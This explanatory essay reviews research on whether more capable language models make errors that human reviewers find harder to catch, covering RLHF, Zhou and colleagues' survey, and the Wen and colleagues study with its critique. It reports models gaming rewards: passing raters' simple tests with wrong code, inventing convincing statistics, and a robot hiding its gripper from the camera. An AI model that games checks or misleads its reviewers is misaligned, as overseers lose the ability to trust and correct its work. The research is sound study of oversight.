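# Whether the errors of more capable language models become harder for humans to detect

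## What it means for an error to be hard to detect

Large language models generate text such as answers to questions, summaries, computer code and mathematical proofs. Some of it is wrong, and people do much of the checking. A physician reads a suggested diagnosis before acting on it, a programmer reviews generated code before it goes into a product, and paid raters judge answers to provide training data for the next model. The harm a model's errors cause depends on both how often it makes them and how often the person checking notices them.

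A common claim is that, on a given task, a stronger model makes fewer errors but each remaining error is harder to find. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced a tool that helps people review ChatGPT's code, states that ChatGPT "becomes more accurate and its mistakes become more subtle", and that this makes the raters' job harder. It gives no figures for this. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports a related measurement. Raters found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' outputs and in over 30% of the strongest models'. But a rater may find nothing wrong with an answer because it is right, so the rise is as consistent with ordinary improvement as with the claim.

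### Why training can reward a missed error

Human judgments of a model's answers also affect its later answers, because developers train on those judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method, RLHF, in three steps. Developers start with a model that can follow instructions. They show people several of its answers to the same question, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then they adjust the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard formula for the reward model, Bradley–Terry, gives the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 0 as σ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are the answers' scores and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any difference into a probability. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If raters prefer a fluent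 answer because they missed its mistake, the scores of such answers go up, and the last step makes the model produce more of them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the problems that better execution of RLHF cannot fully solve, since the reward tracks what people approve of and people can approve of bad answers.

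OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example that doesn't involve language. A robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it put its gripper between the object and the camera, so it appeared to be grasping the object to the people judging the video. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth, which made the failure easier to see.

Only some missed errors have this effect. Raters in RLHF mostly compare answers instead of marking them right or wrong, so a missed error matters when it determines which answer they prefer. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to beat the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Current training also has a part that rewards answers a program can check, such as the result of a maths problem, and raters' blind spots do not affect that part.

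### Terms and a worked example

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) mentions two mistakes that raters can make. They may approve a wrong answer that looks convincing, or mark down a correct answer that they cannot follow. The terms below distinguish these mistakes.

- Error rate: the share of a model's outputs that are wrong by the best available standard. The verdict that an experiment treats as true is its gold label. It may come from experts with no time limit, or from a full set of software tests.
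- Catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer recognises as wrong.
- Miss rate: one minus the catch rate, so the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts.
- False rejection rate: the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly marks as wrong.
- Escaped error: a wrong output that passed review. The share of all outputs that are escaped errors is the error rate times the miss rate.
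- Detection burden: the time and expertise that it takes to keep the catch rate at a given level.

A catch rate means little without the false rejection rate beside it, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches everything. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of flawed step-by-step reasoning, has an example in which language models do the reviewing. With a generic instruction they caught 31% of the arguments that lacked a premise. With a list of error types in the instruction they caught 79%, and in both cases they rejected 20% of the sound arguments. When the instruction told them to look for missing premises they caught 90%, but they now rejected half of the sound arguments too. (That paper uses "false positive rate" for false rejections. Several others use the same phrase for the miss rate, which is the opposite mistake.)

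Suppose one model is wrong 30% of the time and its reviewer catches 80% of the errors, while a stronger model is wrong 10% of the time and its reviewer catches 40%.

| Per 100 outputs | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 30 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 24 | 4 |
| Escaped errors | 6 | 6 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |

The stronger model makes a third as many errors as the weaker one, but the same number get past the reviewer. Someone who reads only approved answers is still slightly better off with the stronger model if the reviewer never rejects a correct answer, because 6 of its 96 approved answers are wrong (6.3%), compared with 6 of 76 for the weaker model (7.9%). The number of missed errors is equal when the reviewer catches 40% of the stronger model's errors. At any higher catch rate, the reviewer would miss fewer errors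 from the stronger model than from the weaker one.

### Three readings of "harder"

Most directly, "harder to detect" means the same reviewer, with the same amount of time, catches a smaller share of the wrong outputs (a lower catch rate).

An error can also count as hard to detect because holding the catch rate steady takes more time or a more expert reviewer. If a hospital had to double its checking time to keep the same catch rate, its detection burden would have doubled. The burden is already substantial for quite short pieces of work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the research behind OpenAI's announcement, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience took a median of about fifty minutes to review each example of model-written code. More time does not always help much. Casper and colleagues separate slips that come from limited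 time, attention or care, which they regard as fixable, from tasks that people judge badly even with full information and long deliberation. They cite the summarisation work of Saunders and colleagues, where evaluators without any time limit missed over half of the critical errors.

The weakest reading is that the reviewer misses a larger share of the stronger model's errors, although fewer errors escape in total. If the stronger model in the table had a catch rate of 60%, its miss rate would be double the weaker model's (40% against 20%), but 4 errors would escape instead of 6. Users would be better off, but anyone who looked only at catch rates would conclude the opposite.

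### Three possible causes

If a catch rate really has fallen, the errors themselves may be subtler, people may be giving the stronger model harder tasks, or reviewers may be checking less carefully. *Tools Fail* (2024), a study of whether models notice faulty output from tools such as calculators, lists similar factors for human reviewers: the kind of mistake, the difficulty of the question and the skill of the person answering.

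How hard an error is to detect depends partly on its type. In *Critical or Compliant?*, both people and models found a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or a fabrication. So if developers eliminate fabrications but not omissions, the average remaining error will be harder to spot. Something like this may be happening in medicine. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models tested in October 2025 with models tested in June 2026 on conversations about stroke care. Surface errors, which can put a reader on guard, became much rarer. Hallucinations (invented information) fell from 27 to 6 and typographical errors from 41 to 4. The newer models still made three critical mistakes, and the evaluation did not measure how easily a clinician would have noticed them.

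A stronger model can produce the whole pattern in the table by eliminating the easy errors first, without any single error becoming harder to spot. Suppose a weaker model makes 30 errors, of which 20 are blatant and 10 are subtle. The reviewer catches all the blatant errors and 4 of the subtle ones, for a catch rate of 24 out of 30, or 80%. If the stronger model makes only the 10 subtle errors, the catch rate falls to 40%, even though the reviewer does exactly as well on each error as before. The catch rate alone cannot distinguish this case from the more worrying possibility that the stronger model gets the same question wrong as its predecessor and is more convincing about it.

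*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that an automatic detector caught errors less often in longer medical answers. The median answer from OpenAI's o3 was 492 tokens (word fragments) long, compared with 204 for the much weaker OpenBioLLM. Differences in length accounted for roughly 35 to 43% of the gap in detection between answering models. The detector was a model, but a person with ten minutes to check an answer would plausibly have the same trouble.

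Harder tasks are the second possible reason that errors become harder to detect. Jan Leike, a co-author of the McAleese paper, argued in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that AI progress keeps extending the range of tasks that models can attempt, while the difficulty that people can reliably judge stays the same. Users do seem to match models to tasks. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, paying users of Anthropic's Claude chose its most capable model for 55% of coding work and 45% of educational work. The overall trend in task difficulty is less clear. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks, but that the average conversation had moved towards slightly lower-wage work because people were using Claude for a wider variety of things.

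The questions a model gets wrong can become harder even when people keep asking the same kinds of questions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight to people and to models. Groups of three unaided raters, deciding by plurality vote, correctly answered about 76% of the questions that Claude Sonnet got right and about 37% of those it got wrong. The raters answered the questions themselves and did not review Sonnet's answers, so the 37% does not measure how often people would catch its errors. The result does suggest that the questions a model still gets wrong are disproportionately ones that people judge poorly.

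Users may also be checking less carefully. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve all of its actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users grant it more freedom as they gain experience. That may be a sensible response to a reliable tool, and someone who approves every step may still inspect the result. The Decoder attributes the growing autonomy to users' increasing trust, more ambitious tasks, and improvements in the product. All three causes can be at work together in ordinary use, so any of them could explain a catch rate that falls from one year to the next.

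### A test that could separate the causes

Collecting more verdicts would not settle the matter. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows why for the comparisons used in RLHF. It models the log-odds that a rater picks one answer over another as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in value that the rater would see after full deliberation, β is how much attention reaches that difference, and η is a default such as a habit of picking the first answer. If there is no such default and raters split evenly, the two answers may be about equally good (Δ is small), or one may be much worse in a way that few people notice (β is small). Only the product βΔ affects the votes, so telling these cases apart requires evidence of the answers' quality from a source other than the raters.

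In an ideal test, a weaker and a stronger model answer the same questions, and people or programs outside the review establish which answers are wrong. Reviewers from a single pool receive answers at random, with the same time limit for each. They never see the same question twice and do not know which model wrote each answer. Both sets contain the same proportion of wrong answers, because reviewers who rarely meet an error may stop looking for one. Experimenters can arrange this by leaving out some of the stronger model's correct answers. If the catch rate is still lower for the stronger model, and the false rejection rate is the same for both, the stronger model's errors are subtler. Experimenters can then relax one condition at a time to measure other influences on detection. Letting users choose the questions adds the effect of task difficulty, telling reviewers which model they are reading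 adds the effect of trust, and extending the time limit shows how much of the drop in the catch rate can be recovered with more time.

Questions can be matched loosely or strictly. In loose matching, both models answer the same questions, and each model's catch rate covers all of its errors. Strict matching counts only the questions that both models got wrong. In the example with blatant and subtle errors, the catch rates are 80% and 40% under loose matching, but 40% for both models under strict matching. Reporting both results is useful because the difference between them shows how much of the fall comes from easy errors disappearing.

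The reviewers have to stay the same because people's scores vary so much. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), five people per task answered hard questions without AI help. One person scored 84% on exam questions where the other four scored 57%, and on a reading task one scored 89% against 49% for the rest. The researchers dropped both outliers. In a small study, replacing one reviewer could easily change the results by more than the difference between two models. The time limit also has to stay the same. The reading task allowed five minutes for questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and a longer limit would have made it a different task.

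The condition that real settings most often fail to meet is having gold labels from outside the review, because the errors on record are usually the ones somebody caught. McAleese and colleagues used some code with bugs that an earlier rater had reported and some with bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose. People typically found the reported bugs easier to spot, as one would expect, since someone had already spotted them once. The researchers also had a model write critiques of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had marked "flawless". When a critique named a problem, a second person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of those cases judged the problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 24%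 covers only answers the model had singled out, but a tally based on the first review would have recorded all of these answers as correct.

Bowman and colleagues describe a design that deals with this, which they call sandwiching after an earlier proposal by Ajeya Cotra. Non-experts judge the answers without help from experts, who score those judgments only at the end. The design needs experts who can tell right answers from wrong ones, so it stops working once a model becomes more capable than they are, except where a program can check the answers.

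*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) probably comes closest to the full test. Reviewers judged answers from the same model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced each one. They saw each question once and had three minutes for a reading question or ten for a program. The gold labels came from readers without a time limit and from software tests, and the miss rate covered only questions that both versions had got wrong. However, the experiment compares kinds of training, not a weaker model with a stronger one.

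## Lay people checking answers from three model families

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested many more models than Wen and colleagues did in their experiment. Their paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, September 2024), covers ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open scientific project. The newest GPT model was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are dated. They are still useful because the researchers both counted how successive models fail and asked ordinary people to spot the failures.

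By "reliable" in the title, Zhou and colleagues mean that a model's errors follow a pattern people can anticipate. The later models were right more often, but their errors were harder to anticipate. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them for addition. Later ones could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which tempts people to use them as calculators. But they sometimes failed at a request as simple as "Add 3913 and 92".

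### Five tasks and three kinds of answer

The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, name the largest city within a given distance of another city, answer multiple-choice science questions, and transform text (for example, turn a patient's medical history into an alphabetical list of prescribed drugs). The science questions ranged from elementary facts to graduate-level problems. Each model received each question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million answers. A program scored the answers, so the gold labels did not depend on whether an answer sounded right to a person.

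The researchers also used a first survey to measure how hard each question looks to people. Each question's score, from 0 to 100, is the percentage of people expected to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24427 and 7120 scores 35, and unscrambling "elmtweoascnednkg" scores 97.

Most benchmarks mark an answer as right or wrong. Zhou and colleagues added a category for avoidant answers, which includes refusals, admissions of ignorance, and text that does not answer the question.

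### From non-answers to wrong answers

The models differ in size and in how much developers adapted them after the initial training. The "raw" models were trained only to continue text. The others were also trained to follow instructions, in some cases with RLHF, and a few had filters on their output. Larger and more adapted models gave more correct answers.

They also gave far fewer non-answers. GPT-3 ada, the smallest GPT model, often produced nothing that counted as an answer. By text-davinci-003, an RLHF-trained model from 2022, wrong answers had replaced many of these non-answers. Non-answers became slightly more common again with GPT-3.5-turbo and then almost disappeared with GPT-4. The LLaMA models changed in the same direction, but less.

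Six BLOOM and three LLaMA models exist in both a raw and an adapted version with the same initial training, which helps to separate the effect of adaptation from that of size. Adapted models gave many fewer non-answers than raw ones and many more wrong answers. Among raw models, the larger ones gave more correct answers but also considerably more wrong ones.

Zhou and colleagues summarise the change with the proportion of a model's failures that are wrong answers, i/(a + i), where i is the share of incorrect answers and a is the share of avoidant ones. They call a high ratio ultracrepidarianism, a word for giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

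This ratio matters for detection because almost anyone can see that a non-answer is a failure. If reviewers accept a share m of the wrong answers and none of the non-answers, they miss m × i/(a + i) of all failures. In an invented example, an early model fails on 60 of 100 questions, with 40 non-answers and 20 wrong answers. Its successor fails on only 40, with 2 non-answers and 38 wrong answers. If reviewers miss half of each model's wrong answers, they miss 10 errors from the early model and 19 from its successor, even though the successor is more accurate and its wrong answers are no more convincing.

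A catch rate can also fall because a model stops making blatant errors, as in the earlier example with 20 blatant and 10 subtle errors. In that example the blatant errors became correct answers, so the model improved overall. In the GPT family, some of the blatant failures seem to have become wrong answers instead, which is worse for anyone who relies on the output.

The early models' non-answers were mostly visible malfunctions rather than signs of caution. When adapted models avoided a question, they were more likely to state that they did not know, which Zhou and colleagues count as progress. However, such replies were too few to make up for the overall drop in non-answers. The models also did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, so an answer was little indication that the question was within the model's abilities.

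The models also made errors on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. It showed no clear gain on most easy ones, except in science, where it was almost perfect on the easier questions. Outside science, a reviewer who checks only the answers to hard-looking questions will miss some errors on easy ones.

### What the participants noticed

In a second survey, participants recruited through the website Prolific, most of them not experts, marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant. They could also choose "unsure" if they could not judge an answer. They earned £9 an hour.

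Zhou and colleagues looked for a safe operating area, meaning a range of difficulty where people rarely accept a wrong answer as correct. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. This fits how hard the answers are to check. Checking an anagram only requires comparing the letters and recognising the word, which is much less work than finding it, and a short sum is quick to redo. But someone who does not know the area around Altea, in Spain, would have to look up whether a model has named the right city, and the harder science questions come from a collection designed to be difficult to answer with a web search.

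People could recognise hard questions, and the models made more errors on them. Yet the participants did not reject more answers as the questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on the model, though some participants may have had no way to tell whether an answer was right.

The published curves plot results against question difficulty, not model generation. They show that people often accept wrong answers to hard questions, but not whether people accept wrong answers from GPT-4 more often than wrong answers from GPT-3 to the same questions. That comparison is needed to conclude that errors have become subtler. The survey is more relevant to task difficulty. If people give stronger models harder questions and do not become more suspicious of the answers, they will miss more errors even if the errors are no subtler than before.

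Zhou and colleagues conclude that "relying on human oversight for these systems is a hazard". That seems fair for lay people checking answers outside their own knowledge. The survey is much weaker evidence about how well a chemist would check chemistry answers, and the researchers list the shortage of expert participants as a limitation.

They also left out models that reason at length before answering. In a later collection of examples, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues showed that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model of that type, could unscramble "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On very hard questions, it and the smaller o1-mini often spent 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Because these cases were hand-picked, they show that the problem persisted but not how common it was.

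### Errors that people would make themselves

A wrong answer may also get past a reviewer because the reviewer would have made the same mistake. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the logical errors of stronger models look more like human ones. In its example of a human fallacy, people are told that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. They are also told that Sally has a king, and are asked whether it follows that Mary has an ace. It does not, because the statement about John could be the true one, and Sally could have a king anyway. In earlier psychological data, 60% of people answered that it does follow.

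The researchers explain such mistakes with the erotetic theory of reasoning ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). According to this theory, people treat an either-or statement as a question about which situation they are in, and the next piece of information as the answer. Sally's king matches the situation with Mary's ace, so people discard the other possibility too early. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) gives the same explanation for a simpler card puzzle, and adds that a fallacious conclusion, unlike a correct one, may not survive further questions.

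Richardson and colleagues used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems, each with a fallacy that the theory predicts people will commit. They put the problems into invented settings, such as an alchemist studying mysterious substances, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. They then calculated the share of each model's wrong conclusions that matched the predicted fallacy and compared it with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

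Models with higher ratings did not solve more of the problems, but a larger share of their errors were human-like fallacies (a rank correlation of 0.36, p = 0.027). The correlation was 0.49 when the researchers measured capability by estimated training compute, which they had for 19 of the models. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica had found a similar trend within OpenAI's GPT family.

The correlation is moderate, and the problems were built to provoke these fallacies. The researchers found no significant relationship between a model's rating and the total number of fallacies it committed, as opposed to the share of its errors that were fallacies. Arena ratings also come from human votes, so a model could conceivably earn a high rating partly because voters share its mistakes. The result for training compute makes it less likely that this explains the whole correlation. Richardson and colleagues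 do not claim to know the cause, but they mention that stronger models may learn from more human reasoning that contains fallacies, or that RLHF may push models towards similar ways of reasoning.

These errors would plausibly be harder to catch because a reviewer without an answer key often works through the problem and compares results. If the model has made an arbitrary slip, the results differ and the reviewer looks closer, but if both have forgotten about John's queen, the results agree and the reviewer takes this as confirmation.

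However, nobody in the study reviewed a model's answer, so it doesn't measure how often people catch these errors. The 60% figure comes from people solving the puzzle themselves. People looking for a flaw in someone else's solution might do better, because they are more likely to ask whether John could have the queen. Researchers could test this by showing reviewers a mixture of human-like fallacies and arbitrary logical errors and comparing how many of each they catch. Some reviewers could also read the premises in reverse order, since premise order affects human reasoning. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order for the models, 68% of GPT-4.5's fallacies became correct answers, and most of the other models also improved significantly.

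### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems, publishes a current version of Zhou and colleagues' ratio in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The ratio, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% therefore means that half of a model's failures are wrong answers, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

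Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported October 2026 rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, even though that model answered more questions correctly than any other except Claude Fable 5.2.

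The practical difference is easier to see in numbers of answers. The table gives approximate figures, which follow from the published rates and scores. (The benchmark's overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which implies that Opus 5.5 got about 65% right.)

| Per 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Refused or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
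| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

A reader who misses half of all wrong answers would accept one wrong answer from Argon and eight or nine from Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 gives 17 more correct answers, so someone who can easily check answers might reasonably prefer it. Someone who cannot check them at all might prefer Argon.

Scoring rules create a similar trade-off for developers. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess can never lower the score, so a model does best by always guessing. Under the AA-Omniscience score, a guess with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong. Zhou and colleagues suspected that such incentives led to their results, since developers wanted high benchmark scores and had usually penalised hedged answers.

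Recent changes within model families support this. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. The hallucination rate then rose to 59% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's models changed even more. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* gives a rate of 88% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro Preview, compared with Argon's 4%. The questions changed in between, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but new questions are unlikely to account for such a large gap.

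A low rate also does not require a capable model. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026, at 1%. The decline in non-answers that Zhou and colleagues observed is therefore a design choice, not an inevitable result of scaling.

AA-Omniscience does not involve human reviewers, and readers could still catch a smaller share of errors from a model that guesses less. If the model declines whenever it is unsure, its remaining errors may be the ones it states most confidently, and readers who have seen it admit ignorance may trust its other answers too much. For these models, that effect would probably not cancel the benefit of guessing less. Even if readers accepted both of Argon's wrong answers, they would have to catch nearly nine in ten of Opus 5.5's to accept as few from it.

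## Paid raters before and after a model is trained on human approval

The models that Zhou and colleagues compared differed in size, age and training, whereas Wen and colleagues varied only the training. They further trained two small language models on a stand-in for human approval and paid people to judge answers from before and after this training. The models became barely more accurate, if at all, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers.

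### The tasks and the raters

One task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY dataset. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and had two answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. A rater, who could read the passage, then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

The other task was programming. A second model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a hard benchmark. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own inputs.

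The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a trial round. They dropped people who did badly, especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. Most of the remaining raters were teachers, writers, editors or college students. For the task of judging programs, they kept 10 of 20 recruits, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering, and dropped those who cheated or tested carelessly. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question, $1.50 for an incorrect one, and $9 for a correct and confident verdict on a program. These raters were probably more careful than typical annotators.

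Raters rated their confidence that the output was correct in steps of 25%. Wen and colleagues counted ratings above 50% as approval, so "unsure" did not count.

### Correctness, approval and reward

The experiment involves three quantities that are easy to mix up:

- True correctness is whether the output was right by the gold labels. A program had to pass every test for its problem (34 on average).
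- The human verdict is whether a rater with limited time approved the output.
- The training reward is the score that the model learned to maximise.

As usual in RLHF, the training reward only approximates human verdicts, and a model can exploit flaws in the approximation without fooling anyone. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier summarisation model that learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure, by writing barely readable summaries. People will miss more errors only if the reward also fails to penalise some of the kinds of error they miss.

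The researchers built three rewards. They trained a task-specific reward model for reading on 8,525 human verdicts on arguments in an earlier study, where judges had no time limit. They trained a general reward model on about 38,700 votes from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had no comparable collection of human verdicts on programs, so they first watched how raters worked. Raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, meaning the ones that the most programs from the untrained model passed. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another and 0.49 between raters and true correctness.

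The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with seven billion parameters. Both first learned to imitate example answers, and the "before" measurements come from that stage. The researchers then trained them with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF.

### How many more errors got through

For each task, the researchers collected verdicts on 250 questions.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
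|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Miss rate after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Mistaken verdicts before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the result.

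Harder questions cannot explain the rise, because the comparison includes only questions that both versions got wrong. The matching is even stricter on the reading task, where each question had only two answers, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong one and only their arguments differed.

The sampling method implies that each miss rate comes from about 100 questions. If each question received one verdict, the margin of error on each increase would be about 13 percentage points either way. Increases of 18 to 24 points are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

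If correctness stayed the same, practically all of the raters' extra approvals on programs, and on reading with the general reward, went to wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer raises both the approval rate and the share of mistaken verdicts, while accepting a correct answer raises approval and lowers the share of mistakes. On programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and mistaken verdicts by 14.4. On reading with the general reward, the increases were 9.4 and 7.4 points. With the task-specific reward, mistaken verdicts rose by 15.6 points and approval by only 6.0, so raters must also have accepted fewer correct answers than before. At that point 58.5% of their verdicts were mistaken, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

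Less careful checking does not seem to be the reason either. Raters did not know which version of the model they were judging. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. The program figures are more informative than the reading times, which are weak evidence because raters who always use all their time cannot show extra effort by taking longer.

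Error rates rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. On the reading task, they rose for 71% of raters with the task-specific reward and 76% with the general one (p = 0.003 for both). On the programming task, they rose for nine of the ten raters, with a p-value of 0.049, only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

### How the errors changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. The invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer before RLHF, but it looked more like real evidence afterwards. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, which convinced the rater that the answer was right.

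The model also became better at selecting quotations. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science fiction story, were robots or aliens. They were robots, but the model argued for aliens both before and after training. The rater who read the earlier argument noticed that its quotation did not support the claim, but the rater who read the later one thought it provided the necessary evidence.

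The model's arguments also became more consistent after RLHF. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave raters an easy reason to reject its argument. After RLHF, the model usually kept to one answer, and its mistakes about cause and effect were less obvious.

Training made the programs harder to check with the raters' usual methods. Many raters first looked for code that would crash in unusual cases, for instance by reading past the end of a list, but the trained model wrote less code of this kind. Its wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters struggled to follow the logic and relied on tests instead. But the model had learned to pass simple tests. Wrong programs from the earlier version typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those from the trained version could pass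 all three to five of a rater's tests.

These errors were harder to see but not necessarily smaller. In one example, the program written before training passed 58% of the full set of tests, and the one written after training passed only 33%. The earlier program had a clear structure, and the raters could see that it failed to handle one condition. They could not follow the later program, and it passed all three tests they wrote.

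The model still got the same problems wrong, but its mistakes became harder to notice. This differs from a stronger model solving the easy cases and leaving only the difficult ones.

Wen and colleagues call the effect "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended". The researchers did not ask the models to deceive anyone or reward them for doing so, and the effect can occur without the models having that aim. If wrong programs that pass two simple tests earn a reward and those that fail do not, training will make wrong programs that pass more common, and a rater with two or three simple tests will miss their errors.

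The researchers tried to detect the effect automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. Similar probes almost perfectly identify flawed code from "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger is present. One possible explanation is that a sleeper agent has a distinct internal state for its bad behaviour, while the RLHF-trained model had only acquired a different mixture of mistakes.

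### The same models trained on correctness

Any further training might have made the errors harder to spot. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, this time rewarding the reading model only for choosing the right answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Raters then judged the answers to a random 160 of the 250 questions.

This time the models became more accurate. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the miss rate increased much less than it had with the imitation rewards. The models that improved most were not the ones whose errors raters missed most, which suggests that the flawed reward, rather than capability itself, made errors harder to detect.

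The programming comparison is cleaner because both rewards had the same form and differed mainly in whether a program had to pass two simple tests or all the tests. Raters were more confident after the model was trained on all the tests, and their confidence matched the facts better.

Unlike the other reward, the correctness reward on the reading task ignored the argument, so it did not train the model to argue better. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and raters often chose "unsure", which counts as not accepting the answer. The low miss rate therefore shows that raters were not persuaded, but it does not show that they could identify the mistakes. The result also suggests that training only for correctness may leave people unable to follow the reasons for a correct answer.

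The control does not show what happens when models become much more capable, because it involved two seven-billion-parameter models that each improved somewhat at one task. A far stronger model's errors could be harder to find for other reasons, such as the subject being too difficult for the reviewer.

### Whether the training was realistic

Wen and colleagues say they used "a standard RLHF pipeline". Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025).

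Chandna and colleagues found that the reading model had almost no opportunity to learn to answer correctly. The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, typically about a tenth of its length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 89% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the passage.

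When the critics reran the training with the general reward, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. Their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. With two options, that yields an accuracy of about 50%, close to what Wen and colleagues had measured.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1 because it could read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

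The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article either, and that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs. The first point is a reasonable defence of a reward model with limited information, but it does not explain why the model being trained should not see the story. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would give it the document. Chandna and colleagues also object that the original paper never mentions these choices, and that human judges in the earlier study that inspired the reward had other aids to make up for not reading the story.

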